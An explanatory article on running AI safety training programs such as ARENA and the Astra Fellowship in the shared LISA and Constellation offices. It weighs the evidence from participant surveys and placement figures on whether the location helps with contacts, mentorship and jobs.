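# Basing AI safety training programs in shared safety offices such as LISA and Constellation

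## What AI safety hubs are and how training programs come to be based in them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research and policy work. Small nonprofits and individual researchers do much of this work, and some of them share offices. A safety hub is an office for people working on AI safety, shared by several organizations, training programs and independent researchers. Two well-known hubs are the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), in the Shoreditch district of London, and Constellation, in Berkeley, California. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues named the offices of FAR AI in the US and Trajan House in the UK as similar centers when they announced LISA's founding.

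The field also has training programs, which prepare people with relevant skills for safety work. A cohort is the group that goes through one run of a program together, and a placement is a participant's move into a paid AI safety job afterwards. Some programs are co-located, meaning that they hold their cohorts inside a hub, in the same building as working safety organizations. A bootcamp that rents a floor of an office block with nobody else from the field in the building is in person but not co-located. For a program, a hub differs from an ordinary rented office because it has residents, the people and organizations that work there long term.

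### What a hub provides

Much of what these hubs provide would be familiar from any coworking office. LISA offers the programs it hosts full workstations with 32-inch monitors, 24-hour access, fast internet, credits for meeting rooms and phone booths, and a pantry of breakfast food, fruit and drinks. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, for established researchers who want to work from Berkeley for three to six months, includes lunch and dinner every weekday, and Constellation employs an executive chef as well as facilities and IT staff.

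A hub differs from a coworking office partly because it hosts talks and visitors. LISA has regular lunchtime talks, a weekly breakfast club and paper discussion groups, and its early speakers included Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. It also invited 30 fellows from two programs in Cambridge to *Dine & Align*, its evening for the UK safety community. Constellation holds a weekly seminar with guest speakers and occasional larger workshops. One workshop, Unsupervised Learning 2.0, was an invitation-only day of talks and discussions for researchers from the leading AI companies and some independent groups. Its speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

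Hubs also offer operational help, which matters most to people without an employer to provide it. When LISA was founded, it offered residents help with immigration and accommodation and planned to add fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing organization receives and manages grants for a group without its own legal entity. Constellation's incubator gives new organizations office space, operational support and introductions.

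Both hubs select who works there. Fox and colleagues described a selection process for residents that weighed fit with LISA's mission, research competence and "cultural fit", and said they would mostly admit people with a track record of good safety research or a convincing reference. According to *Programs*, Constellation offers ongoing access to established people and organizations already in its network whose work aligns with its mission. A program that moves into a hub therefore works alongside people the hub has chosen. This is much of the attraction, but it is also the source of the worry that a cohort will hear mostly one set of views.

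### The London Initiative for Safe AI

LISA opened in September 2023. Its founders argued that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. They also argued that many capable people in London could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family, and that the British government had begun to take AI safety seriously. They thought London would suit training programs because UK immigration rules were easier on visiting cohorts than American ones.

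The legal body behind LISA's office was formed in June 2023 and registered as a charity on January 14, 2025, the date listed in the Charity Commission's *Safe AI London Ltd* entry. Its stated purposes are education and research in AI safety and the protection of the public. Two of its five trustees, Ryan Kidd of LISA's founding team and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, come from the AI safety field.

The early residents included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior; Leap Labs, a small research company; and BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. People from other organizations and universities also worked there, including researchers affiliated with Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Anthropic. Several programs used the office from its first months: ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp; LASR Labs, in which small teams complete a research project and write a paper on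 it; PIBBSS, a research fellowship; and the London extension of MATS, a large mentored research program based mainly in Berkeley.

The MATS case shows that a program might want a hub for practical reasons. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight wrote that the MATS 4.1 cohort "would not have been possible without LISA", which supplied the infrastructure for its scholars and for the only MATS team member in London. Sleight sat on LISA's advisory board, so he was not a neutral source, but the staffing point is plausible because one person cannot set up an office, feed a cohort and find speakers while also running a research program.

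Recent lists of the organizations at LISA vary a little. ARENA, inviting applications in mid-2026, named Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) as residents, and LASR Labs, PIBBSS, Pivotal, Catalyze Impact and ILIAD as other programs using the building. LASR Labs, recruiting for a 13-week cohort that starts at LISA on January 11, 2027, named Apollo Research, IAPS, Tarbell, ARENA and Pivotal. It left out BlueDot Impact, which it had included in its call for summer 2026. The programs chose these examples for applicants and don't present them as complete, so the omission does not establish that BlueDot has left. A program organizer who cares about a particular resident can ask LISA how often that resident's staff come in.

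### Constellation

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety work, started Constellation as a side project and ran it as a shared office to encourage "knowledge-sharing and collaboration" between organizations concerned with humanity's long-term future. Staff of the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) often worked there. According to Good Ventures' grant record *Constellation*, people from roughly 20 organizations were using the space in May 2023, when it was still a Redwood project. Nate Thomas, who co-founded Redwood and ran it for two years, later led Constellation. The office now belongs to an independent nonprofit, the Constellation Institute, whose interim chief executive is Nicole Ross.

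Before it had its own fellowship, Constellation helped run machine learning bootcamps (MLAB) and a month-long Redwood research program on the internals of AI models (REMIX). In January 2024 it started two programs at its Berkeley office, each for about 20 people: the Astra Fellowship, for people moving into safety research, and a visiting program for researchers already in it. Both still exist, and Constellation has since added the incubator and the Generator Residency, a three-month program for generalists. Its research programs team also supports Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships.

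Published figures for Constellation's size vary, and they don't all count the same thing. One job advertisement, Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, gives over 100 people a week from dozens of organizations. Another, Constellation's *Program Coordinator (UX)*, uses the same wording but gives over 200. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* offers fellows access to more than 300 weekly visitors, while Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the call for applicants to its technical track, gives 300 or more weekly visits. Someone who comes in every weekday is one visitor but makes five visits, so 200 people could easily make 300 visits a week. Publicity for the Unsupervised Learning event gives over 200 "individual researchers and organizations", which adds people and institutions together.

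None of the figures shows how many people in the building on a typical day work on a prospective fellow's own subject, which is the number a fellow would most like to know. The closest is the Visiting Fellowship's offer of contact with over 100 researchers in Constellation's focus areas.

### ARENA and the Astra Fellowship

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a taught course of four to five weeks for around 30 people. Applicants need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and they take a coding test and an interview. An optional first week reviews the basics of neural networks. The following weeks cover the following:

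- transformers, the design behind today's language models, together with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them;
- reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards;
- evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can and will do.

On most days, participants work through structured exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help. In the last week, each participant does a short research project, often an attempt to reproduce or extend a published paper.

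ARENA ran three cohorts at LISA in 2026. ARENA 7.0 ran from January 5 to February 6, with 29 people attending in person, ARENA 8.0 from May 25 to June 26, and ARENA 9.0, the latest to finish, from October 5 to November 6. As of November 4, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) listed only an expression-of-interest form for later cohorts. With three five-week cohorts, ARENA has participants in the building for fifteen weeks a year, and each participant has at most five weeks to get to know people there.

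Astra is longer and has no common syllabus. A fellow spends about five months on a research project, usually with a mentor from an organization such as Redwood Research, Truthful AI or Coefficient Giving, and meets separately with the mentor and a research manager each week. Fellows in the empirical stream do machine learning research on topics like alignment, evaluations and AI control (ways of using a model safely even if it may be working against its users). Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* is for people working on policy and broader questions about how the arrival of advanced AI might go, and a few fellows in it pursue their own research without a mentor. The current cohort started on September 14, 2026 and will finish on February 5, 2027, according to the funding directory Granted AI, which copied the dates from the official call.

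ARENA is a guest at LISA, while Constellation runs both its office and the Astra fellowship based there. ARENA chooses its participants, teachers and curriculum, but LISA decides who else has a desk, what events take place and what hosting costs. A guest has some influence (LISA set up an advisory board of member organizations' leaders, who met its team frequently), and ARENA can leave if the arrangement stops being worth the money. Constellation picks the office's residents, recruits Astra's mentors, admits the fellows and employs the staff who later help them find jobs. It can therefore fit the fellowship and the hub together far more closely than ARENA can. However, it has less reason to ask whether Astra would do as well somewhere else, and outsiders will find it harder to tell what the location contributed.

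Although Constellation runs its own hub, it lets UK-based Astra fellows work from LISA as a secondary site.

### Remote, ordinary office or hub

Organizers can choose from three basic arrangements for where to hold a program, and ARENA's curriculum illustrates all three because its materials are public.

Remote study is the cheapest option. A learner can work through the ARENA exercises at home and ask questions in ARENA's Slack group for independent study. Remote programs can add video calls, deadlines and mentors. Astra allows remote participation only in rare cases. The Visiting Fellowship does not allow it and expects fellows to be at the office at least three days a week on average.

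In the second arrangement, the cohort meets in person in an ordinary office, such as a university room or a rented floor. A satellite program, which is a local course that teaches another program's materials away from that program's main site, can work this way. Participants get a timetable, a partner at the next desk and a teaching assistant who can look at their screen. They meet people from the field only when the organizers invite those people to visit.

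The third is the hub, where a program can keep the same cohort, teaching and timetable as in an ordinary office. The hub adds lunches with residents, visitors, talks that the program did not have to arrange, and staff who already know how to host a cohort. The hub premium is how much more this costs than an ordinary office of the same size.

For a decision about location, the relevant counterfactual (what would have happened to the same participants otherwise) is the same program in a different building. If a participant leaves LISA delighted and well connected, some of that comes from five weeks of pair programming with 30 like-minded people, which an ordinary office would have provided too. Comparing LISA with remote study would attribute all of that to the hub. Constellation makes the relevant comparison when recruiting for Astra, saying it expects someone who spends five months there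 to gain more than from "the same work outside of Constellation". This is its staff's expectation, stated to attract applicants. Comparing Astra fellows in Berkeley with those at LISA would not test it, since both sites are hubs and the fellows at LISA are there because they live in the UK.

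## How to turn a shared office into contacts, mentorship and job offers

### The founders' argument

LISA's founders thought AI safety was losing people between training and employment. Fox and colleagues wrote that many strong graduates of MATS and relevant PhD programs still struggled to find safety jobs because there were few openings. Independent research was one alternative, but they believed that people working alone got less done without anyone to challenge their ideas or keep them motivated. Starting an organization was another, but co-founders, first employees and research partners are hard to find without a large network, which newcomers don't have.

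The founders wanted LISA to supply that network, along with small favors that people in an ordinary office can't offer. Their examples were help setting up a package in PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks) and ten minutes with a colleague who will look for flaws in a new interpretability idea. They also worried that strangers could overhear researchers discussing sensitive work.

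Fox and colleagues gave no figures for any of this, and the argument about jobs doesn't account for a possible shortage of openings. If that shortage is the main obstacle, introductions mostly change who gets the jobs that already exist. They add jobs only when people who meet at the hub start something new, or when an organization grows faster because it can find staff. This difference should matter to a funder who wants more people working on safety, even if it doesn't matter to a participant.

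### Contacts

Participants make contacts at a hub mainly by meeting the same people repeatedly. Over one lunch, a participant and a resident learn each other's names and subjects. People at a conference rarely get further than this. After several lunches, the participant knows who understands a given problem and can ask for help without writing a careful email, and the resident has some idea who the participant should meet.

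ARENA reported that participants in ARENA 8.0 repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field at shared lunches and dinners, and one wrote that eating with different people "decreases the threshold for getting help". In ARENA 4.0, one participant came across a LASR Labs team working on something very similar to a project of their own. Another told ARENA they had met people from Apollo and BlueDot whom they could not have reached otherwise. One member of the 6.0 cohort said the most valuable part was getting to know trainees on MATS, LASR and other programs at LISA. Fellow trainees can't offer jobs yet, but they may become collaborators.

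An organizer's main task here is to get participants and residents eating in the same room at the same time. LISA's original offer to residents included lunch and dinner, and ARENA participants still praised both in 2026. LISA now advertises a pantry to guest programs but no cooked meals, so organizers may want to ask who provides lunch and who pays for it. Events give people another reason to mix. LISA's calendar has included a fireside chat with the philosopher Will MacAskill and a talk by Tyler Tracy on automating AI control research, and ARENA participants can attend LISA's building-wide events.

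A list of residents is a poor guide to who will be at lunch. In LISA's early days, one of its founders expected many members to be short-term visitors from abroad or London experts who came in once or twice a week. Someone who comes in once a week is there for at most five days of an ARENA course.

Housing also affects contact, though mostly within the cohort. Participants in ARENA 4.0 complained of maintenance problems and long journeys. For 5.0 and 6.0, ARENA booked better Airbnbs, scattered within about 30 minutes of LISA by public transport. It gave these up because private landlords were unpredictable, its first choices were not always available and some participants had longer commutes than others. For 7.0, it housed everyone in one block near LISA, Staycity Dalston, at slightly higher cost. Participants liked spending their evenings together, and ARENA decided to keep using a single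 block.

The next cohort also lived in a single block, but it was in Canary Wharf, 40 minutes from LISA door to door. Several participants thought that living closer would have brought the group together more. A long journey home also gives participants a reason to skip dinner and the evening talk, when they can meet residents. A program in an ordinary office could house its cohort in one block just as easily, so the bonding doesn't justify paying the extra cost of a hub.

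### Mentorship

Senior researchers have little spare time, but helping trainees takes less of it when both work in the same hub. A resident can give a talk without leaving the building, or answer a question while waiting for coffee. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a LISA resident, spoke twice to each of the ARENA 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0 cohorts, once in the week on evaluations and once about careers.

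Most of ARENA's other speakers came from outside LISA. The table lists the guests at 6.0 and 7.0 and marks those who gave careers talks in the final week.

| Affiliation | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | LISA resident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn (also careers) | Marius Hobbhahn (also careers) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Callum McDougall, Neel Nanda, Liza Tennant | Callum McDougall, Neel Nanda, Liza Tennant, Arthur Conmy | No |
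| UK AI Security Institute | Cozmin Ududec, Joseph Bloom (careers), Shannon Yang (careers) | Shannon Yang (careers) | No |
| MATS | Daniel Tan | Victor Gillioz | Unclear |
| Arcadia Impact | Justin Olive | James Mann | Probably not |
| Workshop Labs | Rudolf Laine (careers) | | Not on LISA's lists |
| Meta | | Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero | No |
| Imperial College | Alex Modell | | No (a participant in 6.0) |

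Of these 15 people, only Hobbhahn clearly worked for a resident. Tan and Gillioz were MATS scholars and may have had desks at LISA, because MATS has used the office for its extension phase, when scholars finish their research and plan their careers after the main program. Arcadia has its own office space and has said that it has no official connection with LISA. McDougall founded ARENA and sat on LISA's advisory board, so he would probably have come wherever the course met.

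ARENA could have attracted most of the same speakers to an ordinary office in London, since, as Fox and colleagues pointed out, the city's researchers and policymakers are all within 30 minutes of one another. LISA may still have made the invitations more attractive, because a speaker there can reach several programs at once and see colleagues afterwards. In one of the testimonials LISA collected from its members, Henry Sleight wrote that they gave MATS a thoughtful extra audience for its guest events and asked valuable questions. ARENA could ask its speakers how much this matters.

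ARENA uses its final week for careers as well as projects, scheduling talks on the job market with time for questions and advice (four in ARENA 6.0 and two in 7.0). It also offers participants one-to-one conversations with alumni who now work in AI safety. Through these, people who would never approach a stranger at lunch can get some individual advice, but the conversations depend more on ARENA's alumni list than on the shared office.

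Constellation leaves much less to chance, pairing each fellow in Astra's empirical stream with a mentor. The mentor's organization proposes projects, and the fellow and mentor choose one together. Fellows meet weekly with a mentor and a research manager, and can also get help in small groups, at office hours and on Slack. Research managers handle the practical side of a project. At Pivotal, a research fellowship held at LISA, they help fellows define the project, get past obstacles and plan their careers.

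Pivotal's fellows work at LISA with external mentors, so mentors don't need a desk in the building to provide weekly mentoring. A hub adds advice from everyone else there. Martín Soto, an Astra alumnus who went on to the UK's AI Security Institute, said much of what he learned came from endless conversations "both with my mentor and everyone else at Constellation". Another fellow, Joe Kwon, said that feedback from people at Astra helped him write a research agenda on secretly loyal AIs. Constellation chose these comments to attract applicants, so they show that fellows can get such advice, but not how often they do.

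### Job offers

Most employers judge an applicant on a résumé, a work test and a few interviews. An employer in a shared office may already have watched the applicant work, or at least talked to them several times. Candidates there can hear about an opening before anyone advertises it and know whom to ask.

The clearest example from LISA is Leap Labs, whose founder, Jessica Rumbelow, wrote that she first met the company's first full-time research hire, an ARENA alum, in the office. She valued the office as "a hiring pipeline" and said members could often personally refer one another to people in government and other labs. Sleight reported that one scholar from the MATS 4.1 cohort took a job with a LISA member organization.

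More recently, two participants in ARENA 8.0 were in hiring processes that ARENA attributed to being at "ARENA/LISA". That wording doesn't separate the effect of the course from that of the office, which matters to anyone deciding where to hold a course, because a lead from a teaching assistant would have turned up in any building. Employers also have little to observe during ARENA, because participants spend most of the course on set exercises in pairs. Their own projects are short, with one in the final week and, in ARENA 8.0, another at a hackathon. For most participants, the realistic benefit is an introduction or an early tip about a vacancy.

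Astra works more like a long job trial. A fellow spends five months on a project with someone who may be able to hire them, and Constellation expects many fellows to join organizations that take part in the program. Constellation's talent team connects the others with opportunities across its network and helps them move into full-time roles. Michael Chen worked with METR, which evaluates AI models, during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Aryan Bhatt's work with his mentor, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, eventually led to a job at Redwood, where he now runs a team. He is also an Astra mentor.

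Some fellows start their own organizations. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, and later co-founded the AI Futures Project with him. Constellation now gives fellows who are starting organizations advice on operations, hiring and fundraising. In all of these cases the decisive contact was an assigned mentor or the mentor's organization, so matching fellows with mentors probably helped more than informal contact over lunch.

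Employers in Constellation's building have also told its staff that even graduates of established safety programs frequently lack the strategic thinking and initiative that full-time roles require. Constellation created Astra's strategy and governance stream partly in response. Contacts in the network can also help before admission, because Constellation encourages applicants to name a referee from within it when they can.

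### What residents get in return

Residents have their own work to do, so a program can't count on their time unless they benefit too. BlueDot Impact gave the most concrete account of the benefits. When it needed extra facilitators at the last minute for in-person workshops with the British government, it found them through its contacts at LISA. Will Saunter, who wrote BlueDot's testimonial, also said that talking to researchers in the office had helped his team think through how its courses were supposed to do good. BlueDot was also working with a civil servant who regularly used the office and could ask researchers there questions directly.

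Hobbhahn wrote that having so many talented people at LISA led to multiple research collaborations for Apollo and useful discussions over lunch and dinner. According to Sleight, several MATS scholars also began projects with LISA members they had not worked closely with before.

LISA gathered these accounts around the end of 2023, when the office was a few months old and Hobbhahn, Rumbelow and Sleight all sat on its advisory board. The accounts are still useful because they name particular hires and events. However, BlueDot and Apollo could have gotten much of what they described from other residents, even without a training program in the building. Recruits are the clearest benefit a visiting cohort can offer, so a program will probably get more attention from residents who are hiring.

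### Choices for the organizer

A guest program has little control over the office and has to persuade residents to take part. ARENA can't require Apollo's staff to come to lunch, and when participants in ARENA 8.0 found the office too crowded, it could only raise the problem with LISA's team. Before booking, an organizer could ask a few residents to commit to a talk or an office hour. A program run by its host has more control, but at Constellation, a fellow's mentor, host and likely employers may all know one another, so someone who falls out with a mentor may fear losing a chance at more than one job. Fellows in that position need someone to turn to who has no part in hiring.

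Seating a cohort among an office's residents gives them more contact with each other but can make it harder to concentrate. Four of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 said that congestion had affected their focus, and there were complaints about talks held right beside the main working area. Pair programming is noisy, so residents may be disturbed as much as the cohort. Putting the cohort in a separate room solves this, but participants may then spend five weeks talking only to each other. A taught course probably does best with its own room and meals shared with residents. Research fellows can more easily sit among residents because they work in much the same way.

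Confident people who are keeping up with the course benefit most from chance meetings. In the interpretability week of ARENA 8.0, some participants said they had got through only about half of the material, and six wanted a longer program, mainly for time to consolidate and catch up. A person who has fallen behind may well eat at their desk and skip the evening talk. ARENA did not report this happening, but an organizer can guard against it by keeping the lunch hour and some afternoons free, though the course would then cover less.

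Scheduled events reach quieter participants, but they fail if the speaker leaves after a few questions, so it helps to serve a meal after the talk. They also don't require a shared office. The Cambridge fellows at LISA's *Dine & Align* were only visiting, and a program renting a cheaper office nearby could try to arrange something similar every week.

Programs at LISA vary in length. ARENA lasts up to five weeks. Pivotal lasts nine, and offers strong projects up to six more months of funding, mentorship and workspace. Iliad's *Announcing*, a call for applicants to its fall 2026 programs, lists a three-month fellowship at LISA, from September 7 to December 4. Five weeks is enough to make acquaintances but short for starting a collaboration. Some ARENA participants get a second chance. ARENA says its alumni go on to programs including MATS, LASR and Pivotal, all of which have used LISA.

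Longer programs are more likely to overlap with others, and trainees in overlapping programs compete for the same few senior people. Iliad's dates covered all of ARENA 9.0. Even in 2024, ARENA's 33 participants were in an office of roughly 80 to 100 people, some of whom were on other programs. An organizer choosing dates should ask LISA which other cohorts will be there.

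## How to tell whether the location helped: what program retrospectives show

ARENA has published a report on each cohort from 4.0 to 8.0, all of which met at LISA. Participants rate the office very highly, and a few have gotten job leads while working there. But none of these cohorts met in an ordinary office, so there is nothing to compare them with.

### How ARENA evaluates itself

ARENA surveys participants at the start of the course and again on the last day, repeating many questions so staff can compare the answers. Most questions ask for a rating out of ten, for example of a participant's confidence in building a certain kind of model. Others are multiple choice or open. For open answers, staff identify recurring themes and count how many participants mentioned each one. A single answer can count toward several. The last column of the table comes from an open question about the most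 valuable thing participants gained.

| Cohort | Participants | Value of being at LISA (out of 10) | Full-time safety roles confirmed by the last day | Named people they met as a main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0, Sept–Oct 2024 | 33 | 8.9 | 4 | Most common answer |
| ARENA 5.0, Apr–May 2025 | 28 | 9.6 | 8, most of them held before the course | 9 of 23 |
| ARENA 6.0, Sept–Oct 2025 | 27 | 9.7 | 4 | 14 of 26 |
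| ARENA 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | 29 | 9.9 | None reported; 4 people in hiring processes | 12 of 29 |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 9.4 | 6, all obtained before the course; 6 more people in hiring processes | 12 of 26 |

### The rating for LISA

The rating rose most between ARENA 4.0 and ARENA 5.0, when ARENA also spent more on housing and cut the paperwork that had annoyed the previous cohort. The question changed too. In 4.0, ARENA asked how valuable it was to be in "the LISA environment". In 5.0, it asked how much "being in-person at the LISA offices" had improved the experience, which combines the value of meeting in person with the value of the hub.

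Since then the scores have had little room to rise. In 7.0, 26 of 29 people gave a ten and the other three gave a nine. In 8.0, 21 of 26 gave a ten, but the average fell to 9.4, so the other five must have averaged about seven. Four participants complained about crowding, which probably explains some of the fall. When more than 80% of people give the top mark, low scores can still reveal a problem, but the scale can't distinguish a good office from an excellent one.

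Ratings of LISA have also risen and fallen with ratings of ARENA's logistics. From ARENA 5.0 to 8.0, the LISA scores were 9.6, 9.7, 9.9 and 9.4, and the logistics scores were 9.5, 9.6, 9.7 and 9.4. This may be because LISA's staff handle much of the logistics, or because happy cohorts rate everything highly. In either case, the LISA score partly measures how smoothly the five weeks went. Several participants praised the meals, the screens and the freedom from chores, all of which a well-equipped ordinary office could provide.

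### Connections with whom?

The most common answer from ARENA 4.0 participants was meeting talented and like-minded people, which ARENA took to show the importance of running the course at a hub. But those people include the rest of the cohort, whom participants would have met wherever the course was held. One ARENA 5.0 participant, who pointed out that the materials are free online, most valued the connections and ideas "shared between participants and TAs" (teaching assistants). Another gave the location some of the credit, citing connections made "through the programme and through LISA".

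Other comments are more clearly about the office. A participant in ARENA 6.0 said that ARENA and LISA had given them a way into the British interpretability community outside academia. One in ARENA 8.0 enjoyed making friends with "random people outside ARENA". The hub does produce contacts, but the counts in the table don't show how many people were thinking of those contacts when they answered. ARENA could estimate this roughly by rereading the answers it already has and separating mentions of cohort members from mentions of other people.

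The counts of people in the table are better for comparing cohorts than the published percentages, because ARENA changed how it calculated the percentages after 5.0. For 5.0, it divided the nine people by the number of respondents and got 39%. From 6.0 onward, it divided by the total number of themes mentioned and got 30%, 26% and 31%. Dividing by respondents throughout gives 39%, 54%, 41% and 46%, with no clear trend, so the apparent drop in the importance of connections after 5.0 comes from the change in calculation.

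ARENA 2.0 took place before LISA opened, but it doesn't give organizers a comparison with a program that wasn't co-located, because O'Rourke and McDougall ran it in the London office of MATS, alongside other alignment researchers. Participants evidently liked that office as well. Of the 16, 13 strongly agreed that they had more valuable connections in the field afterwards, two agreed and one disagreed.

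### Jobs and job leads

The number of confirmed jobs did not rise with the rating, but most of these jobs are poor evidence of whether LISA helped. According to ARENA, most of the eight people with offers at the end of 5.0 had them before they arrived, and wanted the course mainly to prepare for the work. Some of the offers were for doctoral study. All six offers in 8.0 had been settled in advance. In 6.0, ARENA counted offers "to pursue (or to continue pursuing)" safety work, so some of the four people with offers may already have been in the field.

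ARENA said the four people in 4.0 moved immediately into safety roles. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to ARENA's report, was impressed that four people had completed full hiring processes so quickly and asked whether they had joined organizations based at LISA. The comment has no reply. Judging from the 5.0 figures, some of the four may have started applying before the course, but this is a guess because those figures describe a different cohort.

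Hiring processes that began during the course are more informative. ARENA credited the 6.0 course with at least two of these and one part-time role. One participant in 7.0 and two in 8.0 attributed a hiring process to being at ARENA. In total, there were at least six leads among 82 participants across the three cohorts. ARENA called the two in 8.0 "counterfactual placements", but this overstates the evidence, because neither had been hired and nobody knows what they would have found otherwise.

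The true number of leads could easily be higher. On the last day of 8.0, eight people were applying for safety jobs and five more planned to. A contact made over lunch in June may lead to a job the following spring, which a survey on the last day would miss. The small number of leads is therefore not good evidence that LISA fails to help.

Employers also find participants without sharing an office with them, since recruiters can email a course's organizers wherever it meets. O'Rourke and McDougall reported that right after ARENA 2.0, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked its organizers whether any participants might suit them. OpenAI hired one participant, and another reached the final rounds at DeepMind.

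### Selection

ARENA 8.0 received 571 applications for an initial intake of 27, and eight of the 26 people who finished came from safety work or fellowships. Many people who get through such selective admissions would have done well anyway.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant who has also taught on the course, suggests that ARENA mostly helps the field by signaling to other programs who is promising. One piece of evidence is that at least four people who took ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA held in Oxford, went on to competitive fellowships: two at LASR Labs, one at MATS and one at Anthropic.

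James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, answered in the comments that this could equally mean that the course makes people better applicants. He also described an unpublished check of people near ARENA's admission cut-off, which found that attending had an effect. He accepted that the effect could come from having ARENA on a résumé. Comparing people near a cut-off is a good way to reduce the selection problem, since people just above and below it should be similar. But this check compares attending ARENA with not attending, so it can't isolate the effect of the building.

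ARBOx teaches much of the same material as ARENA, but away from LISA. Its participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether it had helped them develop technical skills. Comparing the two programs wouldn't isolate the effect of location, because ARBOx is less than half as long. ARBOx may also have met in a shared office, since Oxford has had its own hub, Trajan House, so an organizer would need to find out where it met before using the comparison.

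Another former participant, who later completed MATS, said the most valuable things about ARENA were the confidence to pursue research, the validation of getting in, relationships with others on the course, and exposure to LISA's people and environment. Only the last of these requires a shared office. This is one person's account, but it separates the benefits more clearly than ARENA's survey does.

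### Astra's 80%

Constellation says over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety. The cohort had only about 20 people, so the figure represents roughly 17 fellows, and each fellow changes it by about five percentage points. The follow-up period is much longer than ARENA's, so the figure is more useful for judging career outcomes.

Fellows' job placements still need a baseline, because some fellows would surely have found safety jobs by now without Astra. Constellation chose fellows it expected to do well, and some had relevant experience. Eli Lifland, for example, was an established forecaster before he worked on *AI 2027*. Even a good estimate of how many would have found safety jobs anyway wouldn't separate the office's effect from that of the rest of the fellowship, including a mentor who might hire the fellow. The current fellows are still in the program, so their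 later careers can't be counted yet.

MATS offers a more useful model for follow-up. About five months after its spring 2024 program, it contacted scholars who had stayed for the extension phase and found that 61% were working full time on AI safety and 22% were doing some related work. Astra's first fellows have had nearly three years to find jobs, so comparing their results with these figures doesn't show that Astra does better. The 36 MATS scholars were split between London, Berkeley and remote work, but comparing these groups wouldn't isolate the effect of location, because people who work remotely often have reasons, such as a family or an existing job, that also affect what they do next.

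### Studying ARENA alone

In *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, Zhang (2026), a software engineer, rated working through the curriculum alone nine out of ten for usefulness and enjoyment. Zhang sometimes found the order of the sections confusing and said studying alone could get isolating. The rating is close to those from people who attended in person, but someone who finishes the course alone and writes about it is probably unusually motivated. Hindmarch says people generally struggle to get through the materials by themselves.

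Leon Lang's *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* warns that people without a partner or a teaching assistant will get stuck more often and for longer. Participants in ARENA 8.0 estimated that learning the whole curriculum unsupervised would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, about twice the length of the course. One told ARENA that the program's main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

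These are good reasons to teach in person, but they apply to any office. Zhang had also met people in Seattle's AI safety community who wanted to study the same material, so a local group may provide some of the missing company.

### Research on working close together

Better evidence on proximity comes from outside AI safety. People who want to work together often choose to sit together, so researchers look for cases where seating didn't depend on who wanted to work together.

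*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Christian Catalini, 2018) studied laboratories on the Jussieu campus in Paris that had to move because of asbestos removal and had limited choice about where to go. Labs that became neighbors were about 3.5 times as likely to do joint research, and most of the effect came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Labs that later moved apart did not collaborate less.

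Both findings are encouraging for a training program. Newcomers have trouble finding people in the field, and contacts made during a five-week course are only worthwhile if they last. However, the scientists in the labs were established, with their own projects and far more than five weeks to start something together. Joint research is also a different outcome from a job offer.

In *Proximate (Co-)Working* (2024), Roche, Oettl and Catalini studied 251 startups at a large American co-working hub that assigned offices at random. A startup was more likely to adopt a web technology if a close neighbor already used it. The effect disappeared beyond 20 meters, where startups on the same floor had no more influence than those on other floors. Social contact seemed to be the main reason for the effect.

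All of these startups were in the same hub, so the study can't show how they would have done in an ordinary office. It suggests that being in the same building has little effect by itself, which makes shared meals more important for a cohort with its own room.

### A better test

ARENA could learn more by surveying each cohort again after six and twelve months. O'Rourke and McDougall planned a six-month follow-up for ARENA 2.0, to ask whether the course and the contacts made there had helped people get work, and ARBOx's organizers have begun their own follow-up. Organizers should keep contacting people who don't reply, because those with good news are more likely to answer. They should also ask how participants got their jobs, since a later survey will record more jobs but won't otherwise show what led to them.

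Participants could name the person who told them about the job or recommended them for each application that reached an interview, and say where they met. That person might be a resident, a trainee on another program, a member of the cohort, a teaching assistant or a visiting speaker, or there might be nobody. Residents and trainees on other programs count as evidence that the hub helped if the participant did not already know them. Speakers count only if they would have turned down an invitation to another building. This would take a few minutes per person, and ARENA could start with ARENA 10.0.

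Even if participants got job leads from a hub's residents, that wouldn't prove the hub was necessary, since they might have found equally good jobs another way. To test that, ARENA would need to teach the same curriculum at LISA and in an ordinary London office. It could ask accepted applicants whether they would be willing to attend at either site, then assign those who agreed by lottery. Both groups should have the same teachers, timetable, meals, housing and invited speakers, so that differences in these don't affect the results. Satellite programs could provide a second site more cheaply, but they choose their own participants, so differences in outcomes could again be due to selection.

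One cohort at each site would be too few people to show much about whether the hub helps participants get safety jobs. Suppose that 30% of participants from the ordinary office had safety jobs after a year. With 30 people at each site, the hub's rate would have to be about 65% to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting an increase to 45% with the same probability would take about 160 people per site, or more than five ARENA cohorts at each.

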